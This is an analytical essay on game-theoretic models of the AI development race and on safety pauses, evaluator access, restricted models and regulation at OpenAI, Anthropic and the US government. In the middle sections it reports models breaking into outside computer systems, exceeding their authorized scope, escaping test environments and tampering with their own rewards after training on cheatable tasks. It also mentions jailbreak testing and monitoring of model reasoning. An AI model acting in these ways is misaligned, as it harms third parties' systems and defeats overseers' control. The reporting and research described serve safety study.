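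Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth almost s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team holds back as long as

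s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which is the same as s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest safety level at which the second team won't try to overtake it. That level is the lead divided by the enmity (Δ/e), or complete safety if the lead is at least as large as the enmity.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so there is a 60 per cent chance of disaster. The second team could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.2, but winning that way would be worth just under 0.2 to it, and letting the leader win is worth 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5). If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the second team could overtake it at just under 0.4 and get more than the 0.3 it would get by holding back. Doubling the lead to 0.4 doubles the leader's safety level to 0.8, and with a lead of 0.5 the leader is completely safe. If the enmity is 1, a leader with the original lead of 0.2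 chooses a safety level of only 0.2.

In this model, the leader uses its whole lead to take precautions, because precautions only slow a team down and speed matters only for finishing first. A real developer also loses sales while it waits, so it would probably keep some of its lead.

The model also assumes that the team with the highest score is certain to win. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) instead assumes that a lead raises the chance of winning. If neither side races, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the size of the lead, σ measures uncertainty about the technology, and e is now the usual mathematical constant. A lead as large as σ gives the leader a 73 per cent chance, while a lead a third as large gives it 58 per cent. A given lead therefore leaves less room for safety when developers know less about how to build the technology.

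Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know less about one another. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, for teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each knows only its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
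| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk here. Knowing the teams' capabilities raises it too, because two teams that know they are nearly equal cut their precautions sharply, while teams that know nothing have to plan for an average gap. The order of the last two columns can reverse, however. If capabilities range only from 0 to 1, two teams with an enmity of 0.5 have a 42 per cent chance of disaster when each knows both capabilities and a 56 per cent chance when each knows only its own.

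Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modeled states racing to build a dangerous military technology. They found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory likely. Unless small leads are very decisive, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge, because states that learn they are far apart compete less.

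### When better safety technology makes developers faster

Armstrong and colleagues treat safety technology as fixed. Robert Trager and four co-authors asked what happens when it improves, and Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains their answer. Suppose researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems and share it with every developer. Each developer can now build the same system at less risk, or a more powerful one at the old risk. Competition pushes developers towards the more powerful one. Economists call this risk compensation, as when a driver goes faster because he is wearing a seatbelt.

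Risk compensation can cancel the whole safety benefit of a breakthrough. Suppose a developer chooses a performance level p between 0 and 1 and earns p unless there is a disaster, which leaves it with nothing. The chance of a disaster is k × p, so the developer earns the most on average at p = 1/(2k). If k is 1, it chooses a performance of 0.5 and runs a 50 per cent risk. If a breakthrough halves k to 0.5, the developer raises its performance to 1 and the risk stays at 50 per cent. A second breakthrough halves k again, but performance can't rise any further, so the risk falls to 25 per cent.

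The developer in this example has no rival. Modeling Cooperation notes that risk compensation can occur without competition, though competition often makes it worse. It also notes that safety research helps most when developers are already going as fast as they can. A cautious developer can still speed up, so only a large safety improvement is sure to make it safer. In some versions of the model, a safety improvement increases the risk to the world, but Modeling Cooperation thinks this is highly unlikely in practice because it depends on restrictive assumptions.

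A cheap safeguard, such as Anthropic's filters, may lead developers both to adopt it and to release more powerful models sooner. How much of the safety benefit remains depends on whether something else, such as a chip shortage or a law, limits their speed.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, examine the incentives of the developer that is behind. In their model, states decide whether to deploy a new technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind isn't very capable, that state waits until it catches up. If the rivals are very hostile and it is close to the leader, it cuts corners in the hope of winning, and the shared risk falls once it draws level. A tie can therefore be more dangerous than a large lead but safer than a modest lead over a very hostile rival. Armstrong and colleagues leave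 out this danger because only the winner's AI can cause a disaster in their model.

### When a leader prefers to slow down

Developers can speed up or slow down in response to their rivals. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment whether to race, slow down or stop. Safety research advances more slowly than a racing firm, at a steady pace that neither firm controls. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

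If safety work is only slightly behind the leader's AI development, the leader may stop and wait for it, even though its rival catches up in the meantime. If safety work is far behind, the leader would lose too much by waiting, so it keeps racing and accepts the risk. This seriously weakens the idea that a lead makes a developer more cautious, because the leader is least willing to pause when a pause would have to be long.

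The leader's choice also depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader starts exactly at the limit of what is safe. If its rival will never slow down, the leader's payoff is 0.3396 from slowing down and 0.3448 from racing at once. Slowing down would lower its payoff by about 1.5 per cent, so it races. If the rival will also slow down once it is level, the leader does better by slowing down. At this level of danger, constant racing and slowing down are both stable patterns. Only racing is stable when the danger is low enough, and constant racing is no longer stable when the danger is high enough.

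Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. They treat it as raising a speed limit, so a firm that obeys the limit gives up less growth. Trager and his co-authors instead treat safety research as making every speed less dangerous. That makes a higher speed more attractive, so developers may use the added safety to go faster.

Fudenberg and Koh also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about secrecy. They find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new models until release, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and can't react, so they can use extra information only to judge how hard they have to race. Real developers make many choices over several years, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's assumption.

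Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares the strength of two incentives to race. Each developer counts only its own share of the danger it adds, and each wants the prize for finishing first. In an illustrative scenario with three developers, AI goes from automating the engineering work of AI research to surpassing human scientists in every field. If the developers race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, it would take 69 months and the risk would fall to about 4 per cent.

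Removing the prize first closes more than 90 per cent of the gap between those two risks when the risk at full speed is 75 per cent, and 69 per cent of the gap when it is 25 per cent. Removing the prize second closes less, because a developer that already counts all the danger has less reason to race for it. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 65 per cent of the gap in the more dangerous case and 44 per cent in the less dangerous one. Making developers pay for the harm they do to others would therefore be a partial remedy in both cases.

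These figures describe a scenario, not the actual industry. Gan assumed that racing developers put half their computing power into research and calibrated the strength of the contest to produce that share. Much of the prize's importance follows from that assumption. If the whole period lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of contest produces that share.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can make firms release AI too early, but can also make them wait too long, because each hopes to learn from its rivals' experiments. Being first therefore has a disadvantage that most race models ignore, since the firm that releases first supplies a collective good, the knowledge of what goes wrong, that its rivals can use.

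### The case for one leader

In most of these models, fewer competitors means less risk. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more firms, the industry as a whole devotes more to speed and less to safety. Merging firms sometimes improves welfare in this model.

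They also find that a crowded industry may keep racing even when every firm would be better off if none did. Suppose a firm would lose 100 in a disaster, whether or not it joined the race, and its rivals will cause one with a probability of 30 per cent. Joining raises the probability to 32 per cent, which adds 2 to the firm's expected losses, but it also brings an expected prize of 5. The firm is therefore better off by 3 if it joins, though it then expects to lose 27 overall, compared with nothing if no firm raced.

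A single leader escapes this trap because it can prevent the disaster by its own restraint, as long as no other firm can build a dangerous system. It also doesn't need a rival's agreement or have to check that the rival is keeping it.

A firm in a crowded race may still do some good by committing to go slowly. Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda's model predicts that competitors would respond by slowing down too, according to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where both teach. In Gan's less hopeful model, competitors slow down only part of the way, so one developer's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all of them. Under other assumptions about the prize, competitors may not slow down at all.

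### The case against one leader

A lead also gives a developer power over its customers, because it can sell them something nobody else has. As with the hegemon in Clayton and colleagues' model of financial services, that power is the difference between what a customer gets from the leader and what it can get elsewhere. If the leader's model is worth 100 to a business and the next best is worth 90, the leader can charge 10 more than its rival. If its lead widens and the next best is worth only 40, the leader can charge 60 more, or refuse to serve anyone who competes with it. The race models discussed here cover whether the leader will use its lead for safety, but none gives it the option of using that lead to make others dependent.

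Safety rules can protect a leader. A $50 million test takes 0.25 per cent of annual revenue at a firm that earns $20 billion a year, but half at one that earns $100 million. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warned in 2026, after several heads of AI firms had called for slower development, that government intervention might mainly protect established firms and their profits. Bueno de Mesquita suggests, more charitably, that firms may want common rules so that they do not have to match reckless rivals.

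A leader can want both to improve safety and to protect its position, and what it asks for may help to distinguish the two motives. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down for safety lets its rival catch up. A leader that wants to protect its position would prefer a rule that keeps all developers where they are.

The prospect of a single leader may also make the race for the lead more dangerous. The main question in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is whether the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage. If officials believe it could, they might accept a 10 per cent or greater chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. A state that expects its rival to gain such an advantage also has a reason to sabotage the rival's work or go to war before that happens. *Against racing to AGI* doubts that winning would allow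 complete domination. If it would not, there is less to fear from a leader and less reason to race.

In Gan's model, the race could end without a leader if every developer published its findings about AI capabilities immediately. None could then get ahead, and each would suffer from all the danger its own research added, so they would slow down to the pace of the common rule. Gan acknowledges that actual publication falls short of this because it comes late, firms keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read the rest.

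Advocates of a single leader mostly focus on the period after it has won, and they assume it will use its freedom well. Critics worry about the race before that and about how the winner would treat everyone else. The models support the advocates only on the narrow point that a secure leader has less reason to hurry, and they give no reason to expect it to be generous.

### How large the leads are

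Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many tests of language models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for nearly as long. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* in The Decoder reports that the lead changed hands 17 times after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. Epoch published the finding in early July 2026.

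| Comparison | Length of lead |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 over all other models, from March 2023 | About a year |
| OpenAI's o1 over all other models, the second-longest lead | A little over three months |
| Leading model over all others, since February 2024 (median) | About seven weeks |
| Closed models over models with open weights (average) | Four months |
| American models over Chinese models, since 2023 (average) | Seven months |

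The seven-week figure is for individual models, and a firm can stay ahead longer by replacing its own best model. In Epoch's data on the index's frontier, for example, OpenAI's o3-pro replaced the company's own o3.

Countries have held the lead for longer than individual models have. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and Epoch finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months. That gap is long enough for an American firm to do some extra testing without losing its lead to a Chinese firm, but other American firms are usually much closer behind.

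Epoch's figure for open-weight models is probably too low. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* also puts the average gap at 8 index points. The best score has been rising by 14 points a year, so that gap is worth nearly seven months of progress. Epoch adds that firms don't always release their best models, and the index can't include models that outsiders haven't tested. These limits apply to every lead in the table. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes, for instance, that Anthropic's partners were using Claude Mythos Preview to find software flaws before its public release.

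A seven-week lead gives a developer time for perhaps a few weeks of extra testing. Gan's common rule would add 51 months, and even the average American lead over China is less than a seventh of that. On these figures, no developer is far enough ahead to slow down for long without others' agreement.

Short leads also limit what a developer can demand, since a customer who dislikes its terms can soon get something as good from a rival. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a home computer's graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. It concludes that a firm would struggle to keep a market advantage without improving its models.

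A lead of a few weeks could become more important if AI speeds up AI research. In Gan's scenario, the first half of the gain in capability takes about 15 months and the second half about three. Gan's equations imply that a developer that stays seven weeks behind the leader trails by about 2 per cent of the total gain at the start and about 35 per cent when the leader finishes. The leader would then have much more power over its rivals and customers, but still only seven weeks to spend on caution.

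## What leading AI firms have paid for, shared and withheld

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed their own work for safety reasons in 2026, usually by a few weeks at a time. They also published research that rivals could use for free, but restricted some of their most capable models to organizations they chose. The table sorts these decisions by who bore the burden, who benefited and whether the firm could exclude anyone.

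| Decision | Who pays | Who gains besides the firm | Can the firm exclude others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing training or a release | The firm, in lost time and sales | People its models might harm | No |
| Admitting outside evaluators | The firm, in staff time and the risk of leaks | Anyone who relies on their findings | Partly, by withholding information |
| Publishing research and tests | The firm | Every developer, including rivals | Not after publication |
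| Reserving a model for chosen defenders | The firm, in lost sales | Those defenders, and everyone who uses the software they repair | From the model, but not from the repairs |

### Pauses after security incidents

In the summer of 2026 both companies disclosed that their models had got into other organizations' computer systems during tests. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. In this stage of training, a model earns rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays" to research but gives no total. The company delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

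OpenAI reports that automated monitoring of its most capable models' reasoning and actions while they train with tools takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the activity being watched. Anthropic's filters for customers' requests, by comparison, add about 1 per cent. After the most serious alerts, OpenAI's staff should stop the work if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. A developer will evidently accept a large, continuing expense for safety, at least after its own models have caused trouble.

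Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes similar steps. The company suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. For several weeks it also stopped using its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. Nolan (2026) called Anthropic the second of the leading labs to reveal such a pause. Anthropic had already spent about a month in the spring overhauling these environments, and had flagged more than 10 per cent of them for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating.

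The pauses protected strangers whose computers the models might have entered next. But a firm that stops its own models from attacking people leaves other developers' models as dangerous as before, just as a driver who fixes his own exhaust leaves other cars polluting. The firms also had more to gain than the driver, because a company whose models break into other people's computers can expect lawsuits and lost customers, and the same models might attack its own systems.

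Some of the work protected the firm's property as much as the public, because a stolen model would be a commercial loss as well as a public danger. From early April, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

It is hard to tell how much OpenAI's delay improved safety. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so 56 per cent of the time, and the new one, Astra, never did. The tests are OpenAI's own. The company credits the improvement to several long-running research projects, so Astra might have behaved nearly as well without the delay.

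In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after further incidents. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. Such a decision also benefits customers, because few want to give their files to a model that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI therefore had a stronger commercial reason to withhold this model than it would have had to withhold one that obediently helped criminals.

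### Anthropic's delay of its next model

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by then. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that smaller research projects continued, and that dozens of technical staff moved to safety work, with more than a hundred to follow.

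Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check either date. Anthropic had already listed the delay among the risks in an investor filing on 26 October, before its shares began trading, and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. The blogger believes that some delay took place, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk.

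The cost is less clear, since lawyers tend to list even unlikely risks in these documents. The shares rose by 7 or 8 per cent on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought. If the finished model is also six weeks late, Anthropic will have given up most of the seven-week lead that the top model typically has.

### Promises that depend on rivals

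Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for developing powerful models, once committed it to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. Anthropic withdrew this commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). PC Gamer reported that in version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic instead promises to apply safeguards, publish safety evaluations and explain how it is handling the risks. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

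This condition fits the race models, in which a firm with a longer lead loses less by being cautious. Under the old pledge, Anthropic was like Kindleberger's leader, who supplies the collective good regardless of what others do. Under the new policy, it is more like an ordinary member of Olson's group, weighing what it would gain against what it would give up. Anthropic has still paused some of its work several times since dropping the pledge. But rivals can no longer count on a pause, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model a firm's willingness to slow down depends on what it expects its rival to do.

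Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that the whole industry should slow down, soon after many Anthropic employees signed a letter calling for coordination. He proposed three steps. Every frontier developer would admit outside evaluators, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. A firm would give up far more by taking the second step alone, and Amodei thought that some forms of it would need government support because the law limits what competing firms can agree to.

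Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for a law that would bind every frontier developer and described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he presented the voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Comparing them with the proposed principles gives a rough idea of how much further the company would go if its rivals had to do the same.

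| Measure | What Anthropic does alone | What Amodei wants the law to require |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one | 14 days | 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend |
| Outside evaluators | One group has access similar to an employee's | Similar access at every frontier developer |
| Stopping unsafe training or releases | The company decides | A government agency can order it |

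The waiting period is meant to slow AI systems that help build their own successors. Anthropic's researchers can still use a new model for safety and security work during the 14 days. Anthropic waits roughly a sixth to a quarter as long as it thinks everyone should. Like the largest member in the worked example, it supplies less alone than would be best for the group. The comparison is rough, because a company gives up nothing by proposing a long wait that Congress may never enact.

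Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that AI might go through six more generations of models once self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days after each would add 12 weeks in all, compared with 12 to 18 months for waits of 60 to 90 days.

A few firms acting as a k-group might manage a longer delay than one firm can. Amodei hoped that slowing down would give safety researchers an extra year or two. American models have led Chinese ones by an average of seven months, so American firms could together delay by some months without falling behind. A year or two would probably be too long unless Chinese developers also slowed down. This helps explain why Amodei also calls for talks with China and, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*,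 restrictions on the chips China can buy.

According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic offered in June to slow down only if every rival did the same. The blog dismisses this as a promise the company would never have to keep, since one rival is sure to refuse. The condition makes more sense for restraint than for most collective goods, because restraint is a weakest-link good, meaning that its supply depends on whoever contributes least. The smallest group that could gain from restraint may therefore include every firm able to build a dangerous system.

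*Coordinated Pausing* sets out four ways to organize a joint pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or agree in advance on the conditions for pausing. They could also hire a single auditor and all pause if any firm's model failed the auditor's tests, or the law could require them to test and pause. Amodei's first step would put evaluators inside each firm, but that doesn't commit a firm to pause when a competitor's model fails. His proposed law comes closest to the fourth option.

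### Letting evaluators in

Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's commitment to give evaluators employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would match it. Anthropic had acted without waiting for OpenAI, its main rival, which then agreed to follow, as one would hope when a leader sets an example. But matching the commitment required little sacrifice, since neither firm had to stop training a model or give up a sale.

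Evaluators could still make it possible for firms to promise greater sacrifices. Like the institutions Keohane describes, an evaluator inside each AI firm could show sooner who is cheating on an agreement to slow down. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun this work. Other leading firms had also pledged, under a White House accord, to use independent auditors or evaluators.

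CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, fearing that the findings would reveal trade secrets. After some bargaining, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can remove narrowly defined passages, and METR may publicly question a removal without revealing what the passage contained.

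Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. The firms also choose who evaluates them. thezvi concludes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither firm is providing the full access it promised, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide.

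METR reported in its first results in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company used AI in its own research. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic withheld from publication most of the evidence METR found most informative. The published conclusion is useful for deciding how urgent regulation is, but outsiders can't fully check it.

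### Research, tools and money given away

Incident reports are among the most useful things the firms have given each other. OpenAI had to admit an embarrassing failure when it reported its agents' attack. The report prompted Anthropic, its closest competitor, to search its own records, where it found three incidents. Anthropic then used details that OpenAI had published, without paying for them, to build simulations for testing its models.

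Anthropic's next experiment produced another collective good. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 faulty environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment, attack other systems and tamper with its own rewards. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. The researchers concluded that a lot of cheating in training can make a model willing to do harm to complete a task. Because Anthropic published the result, other developers can check their own training tasks without repeating the experiment.

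The company also published the precautions it asks outside testers to take, such as cutting off internet access by default. It also asks them to check that a task can be solved, because a model that finds the task impossible may look for targets elsewhere. Anthropic had earlier released Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI to question other models and grade their behaviour. Such tools are easy to copy, so a firm that has built one for itself gives up little by sharing it, unless the tool helps rivals improve their products.

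Amodei says Anthropic gains from being generous. When people choose to work at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In Olson's terms, talented staff are a selective incentive. The evidence is Amodei's own recollection, and the blogger thezvi worries that applicants may praise a practice partly because they want to fit in at Anthropic. Amodei also admits that this method works best for the leading company, and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

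The firms have put much less money into shared research by outsiders. In 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced a safety research fund of more than $10 million, including money from philanthropists. For comparison, Tech Trenches puts Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 at $81 billion, about 8,000 times as much. The firms were much smaller in 2023, and they spend far more on their own safety research. But that research does more than a university grant to improve their products and attract staff.

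### Models reserved for defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through its Project Glasswing programme, the company gave access to large firms such as Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

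OpenAI took a similar approach with Astra. It first gave the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The ordinary version refuses most requests to use these abilities. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to get around its safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI expected these precautions to interrupt legitimate work as well, so a security firm outside the programme has a more restricted tool.

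There is a good public reason to restrict access to the model. A few dozen well-chosen organizations can use it to protect many others, whereas opening it to everyone would give attackers the same chance to find flaws. Suppose attackers could exploit a flaw in a program that 1,000 companies use, costing each of them $1 million. A defender that finds the flaw first can save the companies $1 billion in total if the program's maintainers issue a fix and the companies install it. Finding the same flaw in software that only the defender uses would save $1 million.

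Restricting access also benefits the developer commercially. Important customers can try a product that their smaller competitors can't buy, and the credits may turn them into regular users. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic. The developer decides who counts as a defender, much as the Federal Reserve decides which central banks get swap lines. Outsiders benefit from safer software, as they do from calmer markets, but have no say in who gets access.

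The choice of partners fits both readings, because the companies that maintain the most widely used software are also some of the richest customers. Google is also a direct rival, which is evidence against Anthropic simply favoring its friends. Amodei wrote in October that his company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of its lead of several months. If so, the sacrifice was substantial, but he was defending the company's record and gave no estimate of lost sales. The exclusion was also imperfect, since an unauthorized group gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Tech Trenches.

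Anthropic's later conduct gives some support to the view that access was restricted to prevent misuse. It offered Mythos 5, which runs without cybersecurity safeguards, only to selected partners, and sold Claude Fable 5 with safeguards to everyone else. In November it was holding back the general release of some newer models until its filters against misuse improved. A firm that mainly wanted to sell exclusivity would have less reason to tie wider access to better filters. Neither firm has published enough about how it chose defenders to rule out favouritism.

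### Who would bear the cost of new rules

The Decoder reports that Anthropic backed laws in California, New York and Illinois requiring AI developers to be more open about safety. Anthropic now wants compulsory tests by qualified outsiders and a government agency that can block dangerous models. Tech Trenches objects that a newly listed company can easily afford such tests, while a laboratory trying to catch up would face the same costs with far less money.

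Anthropic replies that it tries to spare small firms. According to Lawfare, the California and New York laws impose some duties only on firms with annual revenue of at least $500 million, but startups deny that this threshold frees them from extra burdens. The burden would also be uneven among firms above the threshold. The $50 million test in the earlier example would cost a firm with $500 million in annual revenue a tenth of that revenue, a much larger share than the leading firms would pay.

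The timing of Amodei's campaign looks less self-serving given that he made similar arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead and has continued now that Anthropic leads, as saanyaojha points out in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*. His proposed waiting period could also hurt the leader most. If it applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own 14-day rule does, a follower could keep using its latest model for research while the leader waited. A firm that only wanted to protect its position would be unlikely to ask for this.

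Some of his other proposals would protect Anthropic's revenue as well as the public. He wants measures against unauthorized distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a better model's answers. Distillation can spread dangerous abilities without the original safeguards, and it also lets competitors offer similar products for much less than the original cost.

The strongest evidence of self-interest is a 37-page draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Politico reported on it in October. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Critics said those rules included parts of the California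 law Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier.

Two days after the full text appeared, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the passage on state laws. In November Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that companies should remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness. The draft may have reflected what Anthropic thought Congress would accept more than what it wanted, but it would have placed fewer obligations on the company than the law Amodei publicly called for six weeks later.

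## What leading AI states have supplied and demanded

A government can require every AI developer on its territory to slow down, whereas a firm that slows down can't make its rivals wait. A government can also use tax revenue to pay for safety tests that no customer would buy. In July 2026, employees of AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked the US government to lead.

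The United States has more AI computing power than any other country, but companies own most of it. Segal estimates in *The AI Balance of Power* that the United States had about 75 per cent of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025, compared with 15 per cent for China. The federal government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. Washington's influence therefore comes mainly from its power over firms and exports.

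### American tests and American chips

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treats AI largely as a race with China. It aims to speed up innovation, build data centres and persuade allies to buy complete American AI systems. It also proposes some collective goods, including research on how models work internally and how to control them. It assigns testing models for national security risks to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department body that was called the US AI Safety Institute until the administration renamed it a month earlier.

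In September 2025 CAISI published tests of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Anyone choosing a model can use this result for free. It also helps American firms sell their products, so the US government had a stronger reason to publish it than it would have for an equally bad result about an American model.

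Chips are private goods, and the US government decides who may buy the best ones. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Nvidia's second-tier H200 is the most advanced chip China can buy under licence. When Trump approved these sales in December 2025, he said the government would take 25 per cent of the proceeds, so it can use licensing to raise revenue as well as to exclude buyers.

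On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department also moved to stop Chinese firms from renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. A policy aimed at China therefore also burdens data-centre firms in those countries, but not their American competitors.

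Chip controls may lengthen the American lead, but they don't oblige American developers to use the extra time for safety. They also give China a reason to find substitutes, as Clayton and colleagues' model of coercion predicts. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, though he thought they were probably many years behind. Trump has suggested selling China the more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the best. Those sales would bring in money and might keep some Chinese buyers dependent on American technology.

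### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for ensuring that problems are fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is not a law and sets no common testing method or government-appointed auditor. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a passage suggesting that it may later "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

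The firms pay for these checks, which benefit anyone their models might harm. The government supplies no money or inspectors and threatens no penalty. It may still have helped by getting competitors to make the same promise on the same day, which gives each less reason to fear bearing the expense alone. But a firm can satisfy the accord by hiring a lenient auditor, and no firm has to delay a model. Trump praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing", according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*.

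Washington has been tougher on a developer that wanted more restrictions than the government did. Segal describes a dispute in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of Anthropic's models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk while still using its Claude model to support military operations in Iran. Segal sees the designation as an apparent attempt to punish Anthropic and intimidate other firms.

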